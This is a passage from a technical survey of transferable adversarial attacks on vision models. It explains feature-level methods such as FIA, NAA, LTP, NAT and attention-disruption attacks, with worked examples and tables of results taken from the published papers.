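*Corrupting Attention* (2026) reports a similar advantage for the last layer in DETR, a detector that processes image features with a transformer encoder and then finds objects with a decoder. The attack makes the encoder's attention almost uniform across the image. Attacking the last of the six encoder layers lowered mAP to 0.97, and attacking all six was no more effective. The last layer again feeds directly into the part of the network that produces the answer, in this case the decoder.

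The most relevant evidence on transfer comes from *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025). They trained a generator, a network that produces a perturbation in a single pass, to disrupt the features of two transformers trained without labels. After testing different settings, they chose the penultimate layer of both transformers. With a perturbation budget of 10, the attack fooled 12 other networks, including convolutional ones, on 41% to 97% of images.

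The method from *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, which also trains a generator to disrupt features, fooled the same networks on only 6% to 53% of images when its surrogate was a transformer trained with labels. The two methods differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. But Wu and colleagues also found that attention in the deep layers of the label-trained transformer collapsed into simple, uniform patterns, while the other two transformers kept more varied ones. If learning to predict labels makes deep features too specific to transfer, the best layer to attack should be deeper in networks trained without labels.

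## Suppressing important channels: FIA, NAA and NAT

After choosing a layer, an attacker must decide how to alter its hundreds of channels. NRDM and dispersion reduction apply one rule to every activation. *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* argues that this makes an attack overfit to the source network. Networks trained on the same photographs learn features of the objects in them, but each also picks up incidental signals that the others make little use of. An attack that distorts every activation equally therefore puts much of its distortion into signals the target may not use.

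The paper's remedy is the feature importance-aware attack (FIA), which weights each activation by how much it seems to support the correct class.

### FIA: weights from masked copies

Let l(x, t) be the logit of the correct class t for an image x. The gradient of this logit with respect to the feature map is

Δ(x) = ∂l(x, t) / ∂Fₖ(x)

It has one entry per activation, so a channel can have different weights at different positions. Raising an activation would raise the correct class's logit if its entry is positive and lower the logit if its entry is negative.

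In the paper's example pictures, this raw gradient is noisy, with large values far from the object. FIA therefore makes N copies of the image, blanks out each pixel of each copy with probability p, and combines the gradients:

W = Σₙ Δ(x ⊙ Mₙ) / ‖Σₙ Δ(x ⊙ Mₙ)‖

Mₙ is a random mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. Missing pixels disturb fine detail but leave shapes and general texture in place. Gradients that depend on the object should therefore stay similar across copies, while incidental ones vary and largely cancel out.

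The attack then minimises

g = Σ W ⊙ Fₖ(x′)

with W held fixed, so it lowers activations with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. The experiments used 30 masked copies, a budget of 16 and ten steps of MI-FGSM.

Suppose a layer has three channels and a single position, the picture shows a dog, and there are three masked copies.

| | Fur | Speckle | Metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation in the clean image | 5 | 6 | 2 |
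| Gradient, first copy | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Gradient, second copy | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Gradient, third copy | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Sum | 2.4 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Weight (sum divided by 2.5) | 0.96 | 0 | −0.28 |

The loss starts at 0.96 · 5 − 0.28 · 2 = 4.24. Lowering fur to 3 and raising metal to 4 reduces it to 1.76, while removing the speckle entirely doesn't change the loss. NRDM would rank removing the speckle higher, because that change has a squared distance of 36, compared with 8 for the change to fur and metal. The Feature Disruptive Attack would push both fur and speckle down, since both are above the mean. An attacker who used only the first copy would also have given speckle a large weight.

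An ablation supports the averaging. It compared FIA with a version that used the raw gradient of the clean image and another that maximised the feature distance without weights. FIA did better by a large margin in every case.

The raw-gradient version is close to an ordinary label-based attack. If W is the gradient at the clean image, then by the chain rule the first step is the same as one that lowers the correct class's logit directly. The attacks differ only in later steps, when the label-based attack recomputes its gradient and the feature attack keeps its weights fixed. So FIA's advantage must come from the masks and the fixed weights, not simply from placing the loss on an internal layer.

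The next table shows some of the success rates from the original tests.

| Surrogate | Target | MI-FGSM | DIM | FIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | 41.6% | 64.6% | 83.5% |
| Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | 38.6% | 47.6% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 | 57.2% | 80.3% | 85.3% |
| VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | 80.3% | 87.2% | 95.7% |
| Inception-v3 | Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 22.9% | 26.0% | 54.5% |
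| VGG-16 | Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 64.3% | 69.9% | 87.8% |

These are large gains, including on targets from other families of convolutional network. But FIA also used more computation, since all the attacks took ten steps and FIA first calculated 30 gradients for the weights.

It also used some knowledge of the target. The masking probability was 0.3 against normally trained networks and 0.1 against adversarially trained ones. The paper chose these values by testing on four of the networks in its main results. A real attacker might not know how the target was trained.

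### NAA: adding up importance along a path

Zhang and colleagues introduced the neuron attribution-based attack (NAA) in 2022 to fix a weakness in using gradients to measure importance. A feature can matter a great deal to a prediction but have a gradient of zero because its effect has levelled off.

For example, suppose a logit equals three times an activation until the activation reaches 2, then stays at 6. If the activation is 5, the logit's gradient with respect to it is zero, even though removing the feature would lower the logit by 6. Masking some pixels may not help if the activation stays above 2 in every masked copy.

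NAA instead starts from a black image and brightens it gradually into the real one. Let α run from 0 to 1 along this path, let yⱼ be one activation in the attacked layer, and let F be the network's output for the correct class. The activation's share of the output, called its attribution, is

Aⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂yⱼ) · (dyⱼ/dα) dα

The first factor measures how sensitive the output is to the activation, and the second measures how fast the activation changes as the image brightens. If the activation in the example rises steadily from 0 to 5, the first factor is 3 for the first 40% of the path and zero afterwards. The integral is 0.4 · 3 · 5 = 6, which is exactly what the feature contributes.

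The attributions of all the activations in a layer add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real image and the black one. The output for a black image is close to zero, so the attributions add up to almost the whole output for the real image.

Zhang and colleagues calculate dyⱼ/dα by adding up the effects of every pixel on yⱼ. This takes a separate gradient calculation for each activation, which they put at nearly a million for each image along the path. They avoid it by assuming that the two factors have zero covariance along the path, so that the average of their product equals the product of their averages. The attribution becomes

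Aⱼ ≈ (yⱼ − yⱼ⁰) · (1/n) Σₘ ∂F/∂yⱼ, taken at n images along the path

where yⱼ⁰ is the activation for the black image. One gradient calculation per image now covers the whole layer. Transfer improved as n grew, and Zhang and colleagues settled on 30 to limit the cost.

They justify the assumption by saying that one factor depends on the layers after the attacked one and the other on the layers before it. But both factors change as the image brightens, so they can still be correlated. Suppose the sensitivity is 2 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second, while the activation rises at a rate of 6 in the first half and 2 in the second. The true attribution is 6. The approximation multiplies an average sensitivity of 1 by a total rise of 4, which gives 4.

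The assumption isn't needed for speed either. The attack already runs the network on all 30 images, so it could multiply each gradient by the change in yⱼ since the previous image and add up the results. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that treating the two parts of the network as independent helps the attack transfer, because the target network may have different later layers. They did not compare the attack with and without the assumption.

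### Positive and negative features

Zhang and colleagues also wanted to know whether it matters more to weaken features that support the correct class or to strengthen those that count against it. Their loss handles the two groups separately:

g = Σ f₊(Aⱼ) over Aⱼ ≥ 0, minus γ · Σ f₋(−Aⱼ) over Aⱼ < 0

The factor γ sets the importance of the negative group. The functions f₊ and f₋ control whether large attributions count for more than small ones. An exponential function emphasises the large ones, and a logarithm emphasises the small ones.

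Zhang and colleagues got the best results with γ = 1 and linear functions, and used these settings in their main experiments. With these settings the loss is the sum of all the attributions, so the separate handling adds nothing to the final attack.

The activations for the black image are constants, so they don't affect the gradient. The rest is a weighted sum of activations with fixed weights, as in FIA. FIA averages gradients over 30 masked copies of the image, while NAA uses 30 copies of increasing brightness.

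With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, NAA fooled Inception-v4 on 85.0% of images, compared with 83.2% for FIA. The gap was larger against three networks with ensemble adversarial training, where NAA's success rates were 50.5%, 50.8% and 31.5% and FIA's were 36.1%, 37.0% and 20.0%. The FIA paper reported higher rates for FIA against the same three kinds of network, at 43.9%, 42.0% and 23.5%. The two papers used different images, and FIA's lower masking probability for defended targets may also explain some of the difference.

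Neither attack had much effect on a model trained with the stronger adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. When Zhang and colleagues combined five attacks with random input transformations, the attacks' success rates on that model ranged from 41.5% to 46.8%, with NAA the highest. This narrow range suggests that the model would have made many of these errors without any attack.

### Later changes to the weights

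FIA and NAA calculate their weights once, from the clean image and altered copies of it. He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack*, point out that the features change at every step, so fixed weights become out of date. Their attack, FMAA, recalculates the masked gradients at each step t and adds them to a running total:

Wₜ₊₁ = λ · Wₜ + Δₜ / ‖Δₜ‖₁

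where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. They set λ to 1.1, which is unusual because momentum methods normally use a factor of at most 1. A larger factor makes old gradients count for more as the attack goes on. By the tenth step, the gradient from the clean image has 2.4 times the weight of the newest one, so the attack updates its weights but still relies most on the original image.

(He and colleagues define Δₜ with the training loss, but their attack lowers the weighted sum. Taken literally, this would help the classifier, so their program probably uses the correct class's logit, as FIA does.)

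With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, FMAA raised the average success rate on nine normally trained networks from FIA's 77.1% to 86.2%. With VGG-16, where FIA already reached 96%, the gain was only 1.7 points. FMAA computes 300 masked gradients, 30 at each of its ten steps, compared with 30 in total for FIA.

Two newer attacks change both the weights and how they are used. *Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced BFA. According to the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, BFA takes its weights from intermediate images produced during an iterative FGSM attack, aiming to suppress features specific to the surrogate, strengthen those that other models are likely to use, and treat positive and negative factors differently. P2FA repeatedly changes the features directly, guided by their importance, and then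 searches for pixels that would produce the changed features. BFA and P2FA had the two highest average success rates among the feature losses in the 2026 benchmark, and Wang and colleagues conclude there that the choice of weights is crucial.

### Labels and other tasks

FIA, NAA and FMAA are not task-agnostic even in the weakest sense, although an attacker without labels could use the surrogate's predicted class instead of the correct one.

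All the targets in the three papers were ImageNet classifiers, so the original experiments don't show whether the perturbations harm other tasks. The argument that object features matter to every network is also about networks that recognise objects, and may not apply to a model that estimates distances, for example.

The weights could also keep the attack from disrupting parts of a picture. If a photograph labelled "dog" also contains a car, the car's features may have weights near zero, or negative weights that make the attack strengthen them. A detector might then miss the dog but still find the car. Testing FIA and NRDM on detectors with the same photographs would show whether using the label narrows the damage.

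### LTP: a label-free generator

Feature attacks that train a generator can also work without labels. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2021) describes one such method, now usually called LTP. It maximises the same squared feature distance as NRDM, but it optimises the generator's weights over a collection of images instead of optimising a new perturbation for each image. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, Nakka and Salzmann attacked the layer after conv4.1, the first convolution in the fourth block.

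Visualisations of the patterns that activate filters in several networks show that middle layers respond to similar textures across architectures and tasks, while filters near the output differ more. This supports the shared-feature hypothesis more directly than transfer rates alone, although the evidence is a visual comparison of selected filters.

Nakka and Salzmann also tested LTP on SSD detectors with four backbones (VGG-16, ResNet-50, EfficientNet and MobileNet-v3). They compared it with GAP and CDA, two generators trained on a classifier's output. The next table shows mAP on PASCAL VOC with a budget of 16, averaged over five surrogate classifiers and the four detectors. The mean without an attack was 62.7.

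| Images used to train the generator | GAP | CDA | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 14.5 | 14.4 | 9.3 |
| Paintings | 21.2 | 19.8 | 10.5 |
| Comics | 22.2 | 21.1 | 10.0 |

LTP did the most damage on average, but the generators trained on classification outputs also severely reduced the detectors' accuracy. When all of them used ImageNet photographs and VGG-16, CDA did slightly more damage than LTP, leaving 9.7 mAP against 10.2. LTP's advantage was much larger when the training images were paintings and comics. Its loss seems to depend less on the choice of training images, perhaps because photographs and drawings have similar textures even when the objects look different.

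The attack's success depended on the training images. A generator trained on ImageNet photographs using VGG-16 changed the predictions of four other classifiers on 71.6% of images on average. The figure was 81.6% for a generator trained on comics, but only 47.7% for one trained on chest X-rays.

In another test, the surrogate was a network that diagnoses chest X-rays. A generator trained on comics to disrupt this network's features changed the predictions of ImageNet classifiers on 70.3% of images, compared with 51.9% for CDA. This may be weaker evidence of transfer between unrelated tasks than it appears, because the chest X-ray network's developers started from ImageNet weights, and it may have kept many of the same early and middle features.

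LTP had little effect on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with Mądry and colleagues' method. That network misclassified 53.7% of clean images. LTP raised the error rate by 3.3 percentage points, while GAP raised it by 5.8. Against networks with ensemble adversarial training, LTP added 33.7 points to an error rate of 24.6%.

### Beyond ImageNet Attack: weighting positions

*Beyond ImageNet Attack*, by another team also led by a Zhang, adds label-free weights to a generator. Zhang and colleagues start from a plain version that lowers the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features. They noticed that some channels of VGG-16 respond to the main object in an unfamiliar kind of photograph, while others respond mostly to something else. To reduce the influence of these misleading channels, they average all C channels at each position:

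A = |Σ_c F_c(x)| / C

They then multiply both feature maps by A before comparing them:

loss = cos( A ⊙ Fₖ(x′), A ⊙ Fₖ(x) )

Unlike FIA, this method gives every channel the same weight at a given position. It makes the generator concentrate on positions where many channels are active. If three channels have activations of 5, 6 and 2 on a bird and 1, 0 and 2 on the sky behind it, the weights are 4.3 and 1. The method uses no label or head, but it assumes that strong activity marks the important part of a picture.

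A second variant randomly changes the brightness and contrast of the training images, because the pixel statistics of other datasets differ from those of ImageNet. The table shows mean accuracy under attack with VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10. The small-image datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN.

| Target task | No attack | Plain | Position weights | Random brightness and contrast |
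|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small-image datasets | 85.4 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 57.3 |
| Birds, cars and aircraft | 90.9 | 51.1 | 40.7 | 43.2 |
| ImageNet, seven networks | 74.2 | 24.9 | 19.6 | 17.9 |

The position weights helped a lot with birds, cars and aircraft. On the small images they hardly helped, and with the other three surrogates they made the attack slightly worse. This may be because the object fills most of a small image, leaving little background to ignore.

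The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The plain attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.3% to 22.5%, but on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, only from 96.0% to 90.4%. With random brightness and contrast, SVHN accuracy fell to 88.0%. A loss that ignores labels can evidently still produce perturbations that work much better on some tasks than others.

### Few channels account for most of the distortion

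LTP's loss covers all channels, but its perturbations disturb only a few. Nakka and Salzmann noticed this in 2021, and Nakka and Alahi measured it four years later in *NAT*. In the attacked layer of VGG-16, one channel changed far more than the rest, a handful changed moderately, and about 424 of the 512 changed little. The eight most disturbed channels all respond to similar circular textures, and the generator added nearly the same circular pattern to every image.

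Nakka and Alahi suggest that one image can't disrupt every concept at once because the objectives conflict. The squared-distance loss probably contributes too, since changing one activation by 10 adds 100 to the loss, while changing ten activations by 1 each adds only 10. If a repeated texture can change a few related channels a lot, training does little to make the generator disturb the others.

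LTP's success therefore depends on how much the target relies on those textures. Most channels were nearly intact at the attacked layer, yet the perturbations still transferred well. This complicates the usual explanation of feature attacks, that later layers fail because the whole feature map has lost its information.

### NAT: one generator for each channel

The neuron attack for transferability (NAT) replaces the sum over all channels with the squared distance for a single channel j:

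‖F_j(x′) − F_j(x)‖²

Nakka and Alahi built the attack in three stages, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and the same layer as LTP:

1. They trained 512 generators, one for each channel, on about 3% of the ImageNet training set. Each took 15 minutes, or 128 hours in total.
2. They tested the generators on a second classifier, DenseNet-121, and kept the 40 that transferred best.
3. They trained those 40 on the full ImageNet training set.

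Unlike FIA, NAT chooses its channels once for all images and isn't specifically designed to suppress them. The attacked activations can't go below zero, so an activation of 5 can fall by at most 5 but rise by much more. The loss therefore favours exaggerating a channel. This fits the generators' output before clipping, in which each channel produces a distinctive texture.

The loss needs no labels, but the selection stage uses a classifier's predictions, so the chosen channels matter for classification. A different set might work better against detectors, but Nakka and Alahi did not test this.

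The attack was tested on 41 ImageNet classifiers with a perturbation budget of 10. The figures are the percentage of images on which the target classifier's prediction changed. When the attack gets 10 or 40 attempts per image, it succeeds if at least one attempt changes the prediction.

| Attack | 16 convolutional networks | 7 transformers | 18 hybrid or efficient networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 59.2 | 16.0 | 27.2 |
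| CDA | 60.9 | 17.9 | 34.2 |
| Beyond ImageNet Attack, plain | 64.8 | 18.9 | 32.7 |
| LTP | 71.5 | 15.5 | 35.4 |
| NAT, one attempt | 84.0 | 25.0 | 53.6 |
| NAT, ten attempts | 93.9 | 44.9 | 74.1 |
| NAT, 40 attempts | 96.2 | 53.5 | 79.1 |

With one attempt, NAT beat the best earlier generator by 12.5 points on convolutional networks, but by only 6.1 on transformers. On the two standard vision transformers, it changed 18.0% and 18.1% of predictions, slightly fewer than the 19.2% and 18.8% changed by the plain version of *Beyond ImageNet Attack*. Its gains on transformers came from other designs, such as Swin (28.8%) and BEiT (30.5%).

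The last column also mixes different kinds of network. NAT reached 70.9% on ConvNeXt and 60.6% on EfficientNet, which are both convolutional, but only 19.2% on CrossViT, a transformer. The average of 53.6% therefore overstates how well the attack transfers to networks that rely on attention.

The results for 10 and 40 attempts require feedback from the target. The earlier generators had only one attempt, so these rows can't show that separate channels are better than, say, 10 LTP generators trained on different layers.

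Nakka and Alahi take the improvement as evidence that the generators complement one another. On transformers, though, many of the generators must succeed on the same images. If ten generators each changed 10% of predictions independently, at least one would succeed on 65% of images. The actual figure was 44.9%, even though the first generator alone reached 25.0%.

Using DenseNet-121 for the selection stage made little difference with 40 attempts. When Nakka and Alahi selected channels using VGG-16 itself, the transformer figure fell by only about two points. They did not report this comparison for a single attempt, where the ranking matters most. One generator was the best of the 40 on 23 of the 41 targets, so choosing a channel well can matter a great deal.

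NAT also transferred to convolutional classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft. Mean accuracy was 90.8% without an attack, 50.1% under LTP and 40.9% under NAT with one attempt. Ten attempts lowered it to 18.0%, and 40 attempts to 12.4%. With one attempt, NAT was much stronger than LTP on SENet-154 but weaker on the bird and aircraft classifiers with a ResNet-50 backbone.

Nakka and Alahi compared NAT only with the plain version of *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, which left mean accuracy at 50.9%. The version with position weights had already lowered it to 40.7% on the same three tasks, with the same surrogate and budget. On these tasks, weighting positions by their average activity did as well as training 512 generators and selecting the best channel.

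## Reducing feature diversity in vision transformers, 2024

NAT's perturbations came from a convolutional network and transferred poorly to standard vision transformers. In *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead used a transformer as the surrogate, with a loss similar to that of dispersion reduction. Their attack makes an image's tokens more alike, so that the features no longer distinguish one part of the image from another.

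### Feature collapse

Tokens tend to become more similar as they pass through a transformer's blocks, which is known as feature collapse. The main cause is attention, which replaces each token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the averaging reduces differences between tokens.

Suppose two tokens have values of 8 and 0 in some channel, and each attends to itself with weight 0.75 and to the other with weight 0.25. One round of attention changes the values to 6 and 2, and a second changes them to 5 and 3. The average stays at 4, while the gap between the values halves each round.

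Other parts of the transformer block counteract attention's tendency to make tokens more alike. A skip connection adds each token's old value to its new one, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, can enlarge the remaining differences. Gao and colleagues found that from about layer 4 onwards, attention itself preserved almost nothing except what the tokens had in common. The differences that deeper layers need therefore survive mainly through the skip connections, and an attack that shrinks these differences speeds up a loss that is already happening.

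### The loss, and how it differs from dispersion

Let z be the feature map of one layer, with n tokens z₁ to zₙ of d channels each, and let z̄ be the average token. The diversity of the map is

r(z) = √[ Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖² ]

which is zero when all the tokens are identical. The attack lowers

Σₖ [ log r(zₖ) ]^β

where the sum runs over the attacked layers, zₖ is the feature map of layer k, and β controls how strongly the attack pushes towards collapse. The loss needs no label or head.

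Dispersion reduction, as Lu and colleagues defined it in 2020, lowers the standard deviation of all the activations together. The sum of squares behind that standard deviation has two parts:

Σ (activation − m)² = r(z)² + n · Σ_c (z̄_c − m)²

Here m is the mean of the whole map and z̄_c is the mean of channel c. The first part measures differences between tokens and the second measures differences between channels. Dispersion reduction lowers both, while the feature diversity attack lowers only the first.

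For example, two tokens with activations (8, 2) and (4, 0) have an average of (6, 1). If the attack turns both into (6, 1), the diversity falls to zero, but the standard deviation of the map falls only from 3.4 to 2.9. The collapsed map still shows that the first channel's pattern is stronger than the second's, but not where in the image either pattern occurs.

The distinction matters even more at the point where Gao and colleagues apply their loss, just after the second normalisation step in each block. This step rescales every token so that its activations have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. (It then applies learned adjustments to each channel, which the next calculation leaves out.) The standard deviation of the whole map is then 1 for every image, so dispersion reduction would have nothing to lower. Diversity can still change, because

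r(z)² = nd − n · ‖z̄‖²

When tokens point in different directions, they partly cancel, so the average token is short. Lowering diversity turns them towards a common direction. Gao and colleagues did not include dispersion reduction among their baselines, but this algebra suggests it would do badly at these layers.

Gao and colleagues chose which layers to attack using centred kernel alignment, a measure of how similarly two layers represent the same images. On 50 clean images, the layers of a version of DeiT-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet, fell into three groups. They attacked the middle group, layers 5 to 9, reasoning that earlier features carry too little information for classification and that later ones fit the particular model's head. For the larger ViT-L, they stopped at layer 12 because they judged the rest of its middle group too specific to that model.

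### Transfer to other classifiers

The attack ran for 30 steps of size 3, with a budget of 16. The baselines kept their default settings, which Gao and colleagues say made a difference of at most 0.5%.

The table shows the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet photographs for which each target model's prediction changed. The surrogate was ViT-L. PNA (Pay No Attention) is a label-based attack for transformers that ignores the attention step when computing gradients. The last column shows the feature diversity attack with momentum added, as in MI-FGSM. Mixer-B mixes information between patches with fully connected layers instead of attention or convolution.

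| Target | Type | MI-FGSM | PNA | Feature diversity | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 48.4 | 53.8 | 56.5 | 59.5 |
| TNT-S | Transformer | 28.4 | 40.1 | 40.2 | 43.1 |
| Mixer-B | Fully connected | 35.1 | 52.4 | 64.6 | 68.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 35.0 | 36.7 | 37.3 | 40.0 |

The attack clearly beat MI-FGSM on the two transformers and on Mixer-B. On ResNet-50 it led by only 2.3 points, a small margin for a test on 1,000 images, and another transformer baseline reached 38.9%. Reducing feature diversity on a transformer therefore did not close the gap between transformers and convolutional networks.

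The feature diversity attack's advantage over PNA also depended on the surrogate. With the distilled version of DeiT-B, PNA changed 38.0% of TNT-S's predictions and 57.4% of Mixer-B's, while the feature diversity attack changed 37.9% and 58.2%. Adding momentum to the feature diversity attack raised its figures to 46.2% and 70.5%, so much of its lead in that comparison came from momentum.

### Detection, segmentation, pose and depth

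Gao and colleagues then tested their perturbations on four other tasks. None of the target models used the attacked DeiT network as its backbone. ViTPose is built on a plain vision transformer similar to DeiT, SegFormer and Swin are transformers with other designs, and DETR usually has a ResNet in front of its transformer. The surrogate for these results was DeiT-S, which has about a quarter of DeiT-B's parameters.

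| Target | Task and measure | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | Detection, mAP | 44.0 | 14.8 |
| SegFormer | Segmentation, mIoU | 78.6 | 30.2 |
| ViTPose-B | Body pose, average precision | 75.5 | 44.1 |
| Swin-v2 | Depth, relative error | 0.089 | 0.120 |

Higher numbers mean more damage for depth and less for the other tasks. DeiT-B gave almost the same results as DeiT-S.

This is a wider range of tasks than Lu and colleagues tested. The attack severely damages detection and segmentation but affects depth estimation much less, raising its average error from about 9% of the true distance to 12%. This smaller effect is surprising if the attack works by removing the differences between places in the image.

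The experiment did not compare the perturbations with a label-based attack or random noise. It shows that they transfer across tasks and backbones, but not that reducing diversity is the reason. An earlier attack on the same family of surrogates provides part of the missing comparison, because it uses a classification loss and also has results for DETR.

### Self-ensemble and token refinement

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) developed that attack in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*. (Naseer had also led the work on NRDM.) They started by observing that larger transformers made worse surrogates. With a budget of 16 and ten steps, MI-FGSM perturbations from DeiT-T fooled ViT-L on 63.8% of images. Perturbations from DeiT-B, which has about 17 times as many parameters, fooled it on 57.5%.

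Using ViT-L as the surrogate may therefore have made MI-FGSM look weak in Gao and colleagues' comparison. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025), plain MI-FGSM perturbations generated on the smaller ViT-B fooled 12 other networks on an average of 50.9% of images.

Naseer and colleagues asked whether large transformers have features that transfer badly or whether the usual attacks fail to use those features. An ordinary attack computes its loss from the class token after the last block, so the earlier blocks affect the perturbation only indirectly. But a class token also comes out of every earlier block. The self-ensemble sends each of these tokens through the network's own classification head and maximises the sum of the losses:

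Σₖ J( g(qₖ(x′)), y )

where qₖ is the class token after block k, g is the head and J is the classification loss. One transformer with 12 blocks thus becomes 12 classifiers of increasing depth.

The early classifiers are poor, because training fitted the head only to the last class token. In the DeiT models, the accuracy of the first six was almost zero. Token refinement adds a small module after each block to correct this mismatch:

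1. It arranges the 196 patch tokens in a grid of 14 by 14, applies a convolutional block and averages the result into a single token.
2. It passes the class token through one linear layer.
3. It adds the two together and sends the sum to the head.

Naseer and colleagues left the transformer's weights unchanged and trained only these modules, for one pass through the ImageNet training set. The next table gives success rates for MI-FGSM with DeiT-B as the surrogate.

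| Target | MI-FGSM | With self-ensemble | With refinement as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 44.7% | 54.3% | 70.2% |
| DenseNet-201 | 52.1% | 63.3% | 79.1% |
| ViT-L | 57.5% | 70.4% | 81.3% |

The gains were as large on the convolutional networks as on the transformer. This suggests that a transformer's features contain much that an attack can use against convolutional networks, but that optimizing a loss at the output exploits little of it. Refinement helped less when the starting attack was DIM, raising success on ResNet-152 from 78.4% to 84.9% but making no difference on ViT-L.

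The attack still needs a label and a head, although the surrogate's own prediction can replace the true label. Naseer and colleagues used such predictions in their tests on other tasks, where the target models again differed from the surrogate. With DeiT-B as the surrogate, plain DIM lowered DETR's score from 38.5 mAP on clean images to 19.9, and DIM with self-ensemble and refinement lowered it to 11.1.

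These results can be roughly compared with those of the feature diversity attack, since both used DeiT surrogates and a budget of 16. With DeiT-S, the feature diversity attack left DETR with 34% of its clean score. Plain DIM left 53%, and DIM with both additions left 31%. Attacking internal features seems to have helped a lot compared with using only the output, but attacks that use labels could benefit too. The clean scores and the number of steps differed between the two papers, so the small gap between 34% and 31% means little. Gao and colleagues compared their attack with the self-ensemble on classifiers, but left out token refinement because it requires extra training.

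The second cross-task target was DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, whose attention maps can serve as rough segmentations. Its overlap score (intersection over union) was 42.7 on clean images. Plain DIM from DeiT-B lowered it to 32.0, and DIM with the additions lowered it only a little further, to 31.0. The same additions had almost halved DETR's remaining score, so that improvement did not carry over to DINO. It is hard to tell whether DINO is robust to the stronger attack or whether any badly disrupted attention map would score about 31. A test with random noise or unrelated images could have settled this.

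### Attacking attention directly

In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) changed where a transformer's tokens direct their attention. Their loss multiplies each attention weight for the attacked image by the corresponding weight for the clean image, and averages the products over pairs of patch tokens. Minimising this loss moves attention away from the patches that received the most in the clean image.

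Suppose a token's attention weights over three patches are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The dot product of these weights with themselves is 0.54. If the attack reverses them to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), their dot product with the original weights falls to 0.18. Feature collapse could limit this drop. If clean attention is already spread evenly over the patches, moving it from one patch to another leaves the dot product unchanged.

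Silva and colleagues applied the loss to the last layer, which worked slightly better than earlier layers in preliminary tests. They combined it with a second loss that moves the image's embedding, its final list of features, away from the clean image's embedding. Their published formula would pull the two embeddings together, so the sign is probably a mistake. The program runs for 250 steps and rebalances the two losses at each step.

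In the table, higher numbers mean more damage for classification, retrieval and depth, but less damage for captioning and segmentation. The retrieval figure is the share of images for which the correct caption no longer ranked first. The last column gives results for an attack on the task's own output.

| Task, backbone and budget | Clean | Attention loss | Embedding loss | Both | Attack on the output |
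|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification success rate (%), ViT-L, 2 | – | 83.5 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 99.8 |
| Retrieval success rate (%), CLIP ViT-B, 2 | – | 97.1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | – |
| Captioning (CIDEr), CLIP ViT-L, 8 | 129.1 | 7.9 | 19.4 | 7.2 | – |
| Segmentation (mIoU), DINOv2 ViT-B, 8 | 45.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Depth (error), DINOv2 ViT-B, 8 | 0.46 | 1.35 | 1.07 | 1.34 | 2.74 |

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. The embedding loss did better on classification and retrieval, which depend on a summary of the whole image. The attention loss did better on captioning, segmentation and depth, which Silva and colleagues attribute to those tasks' dependence on spatial relations. So the choice of what to disrupt can favour some tasks over others, even when the loss needs no label.

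Unlike in the cross-task tests of 2021 and 2024, the targets here ran on the attacked backbone. Captioning is the one doubtful case, because the paper names two versions of the captioning system, BLIP-2. One uses the attacked CLIP encoder, and the other normally has a larger encoder. The captioning score collapsed, which suggests that the test used the first version, since the attack transferred poorly elsewhere.

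Silva and colleagues argue that one perturbation is enough to attack every task that shares a backbone. This follows from their loss, which does not depend on the task head. But they used different photographs for depth and segmentation, and different CLIP encoders for retrieval and captioning, so they never scored the same attacked image on two of these tasks.

They did test transfer to other backbones, using caption retrieval and perturbations made with CLIP's ViT-B encoder. The combined attack succeeded on 2.4% of images against ALBEF and 5.5% against TCL, two other models trained on images and text, and on 6.4% against a version of CLIP with a ResNet-101 encoder. SGA, an attack that also uses the captions, did better on all three but reached only 11.2% on the ResNet. If these tests used the same budget of 2 as the other retrieval experiments, a larger perturbation might have transferred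 better. At that size, however, a perturbation that defeated retrieval almost completely on the backbone it was made with had very little effect on the other three models.

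## A 2026 benchmark against transformers and adversarially trained models

Papers that introduce an attack usually use their own surrogates, targets and baselines, so their results are hard to compare. Two benchmarks, from 2023 and 2026, tested many attacks under common conditions. Both covered only image classifiers, so they can't show whether an attack works across tasks. But both include transformers, and the 2026 benchmark adds an adversarially trained model. Most of the original experiments didn't include these targets.

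### Feature losses with a stronger optimiser, 2023

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 30 attacks on ten networks, each of which also served as a surrogate. It used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all ten networks classified correctly, so ordinary mistakes did not count as successful attacks. The perturbation budget was 8, and the attacks ran for 100 steps of size 1.

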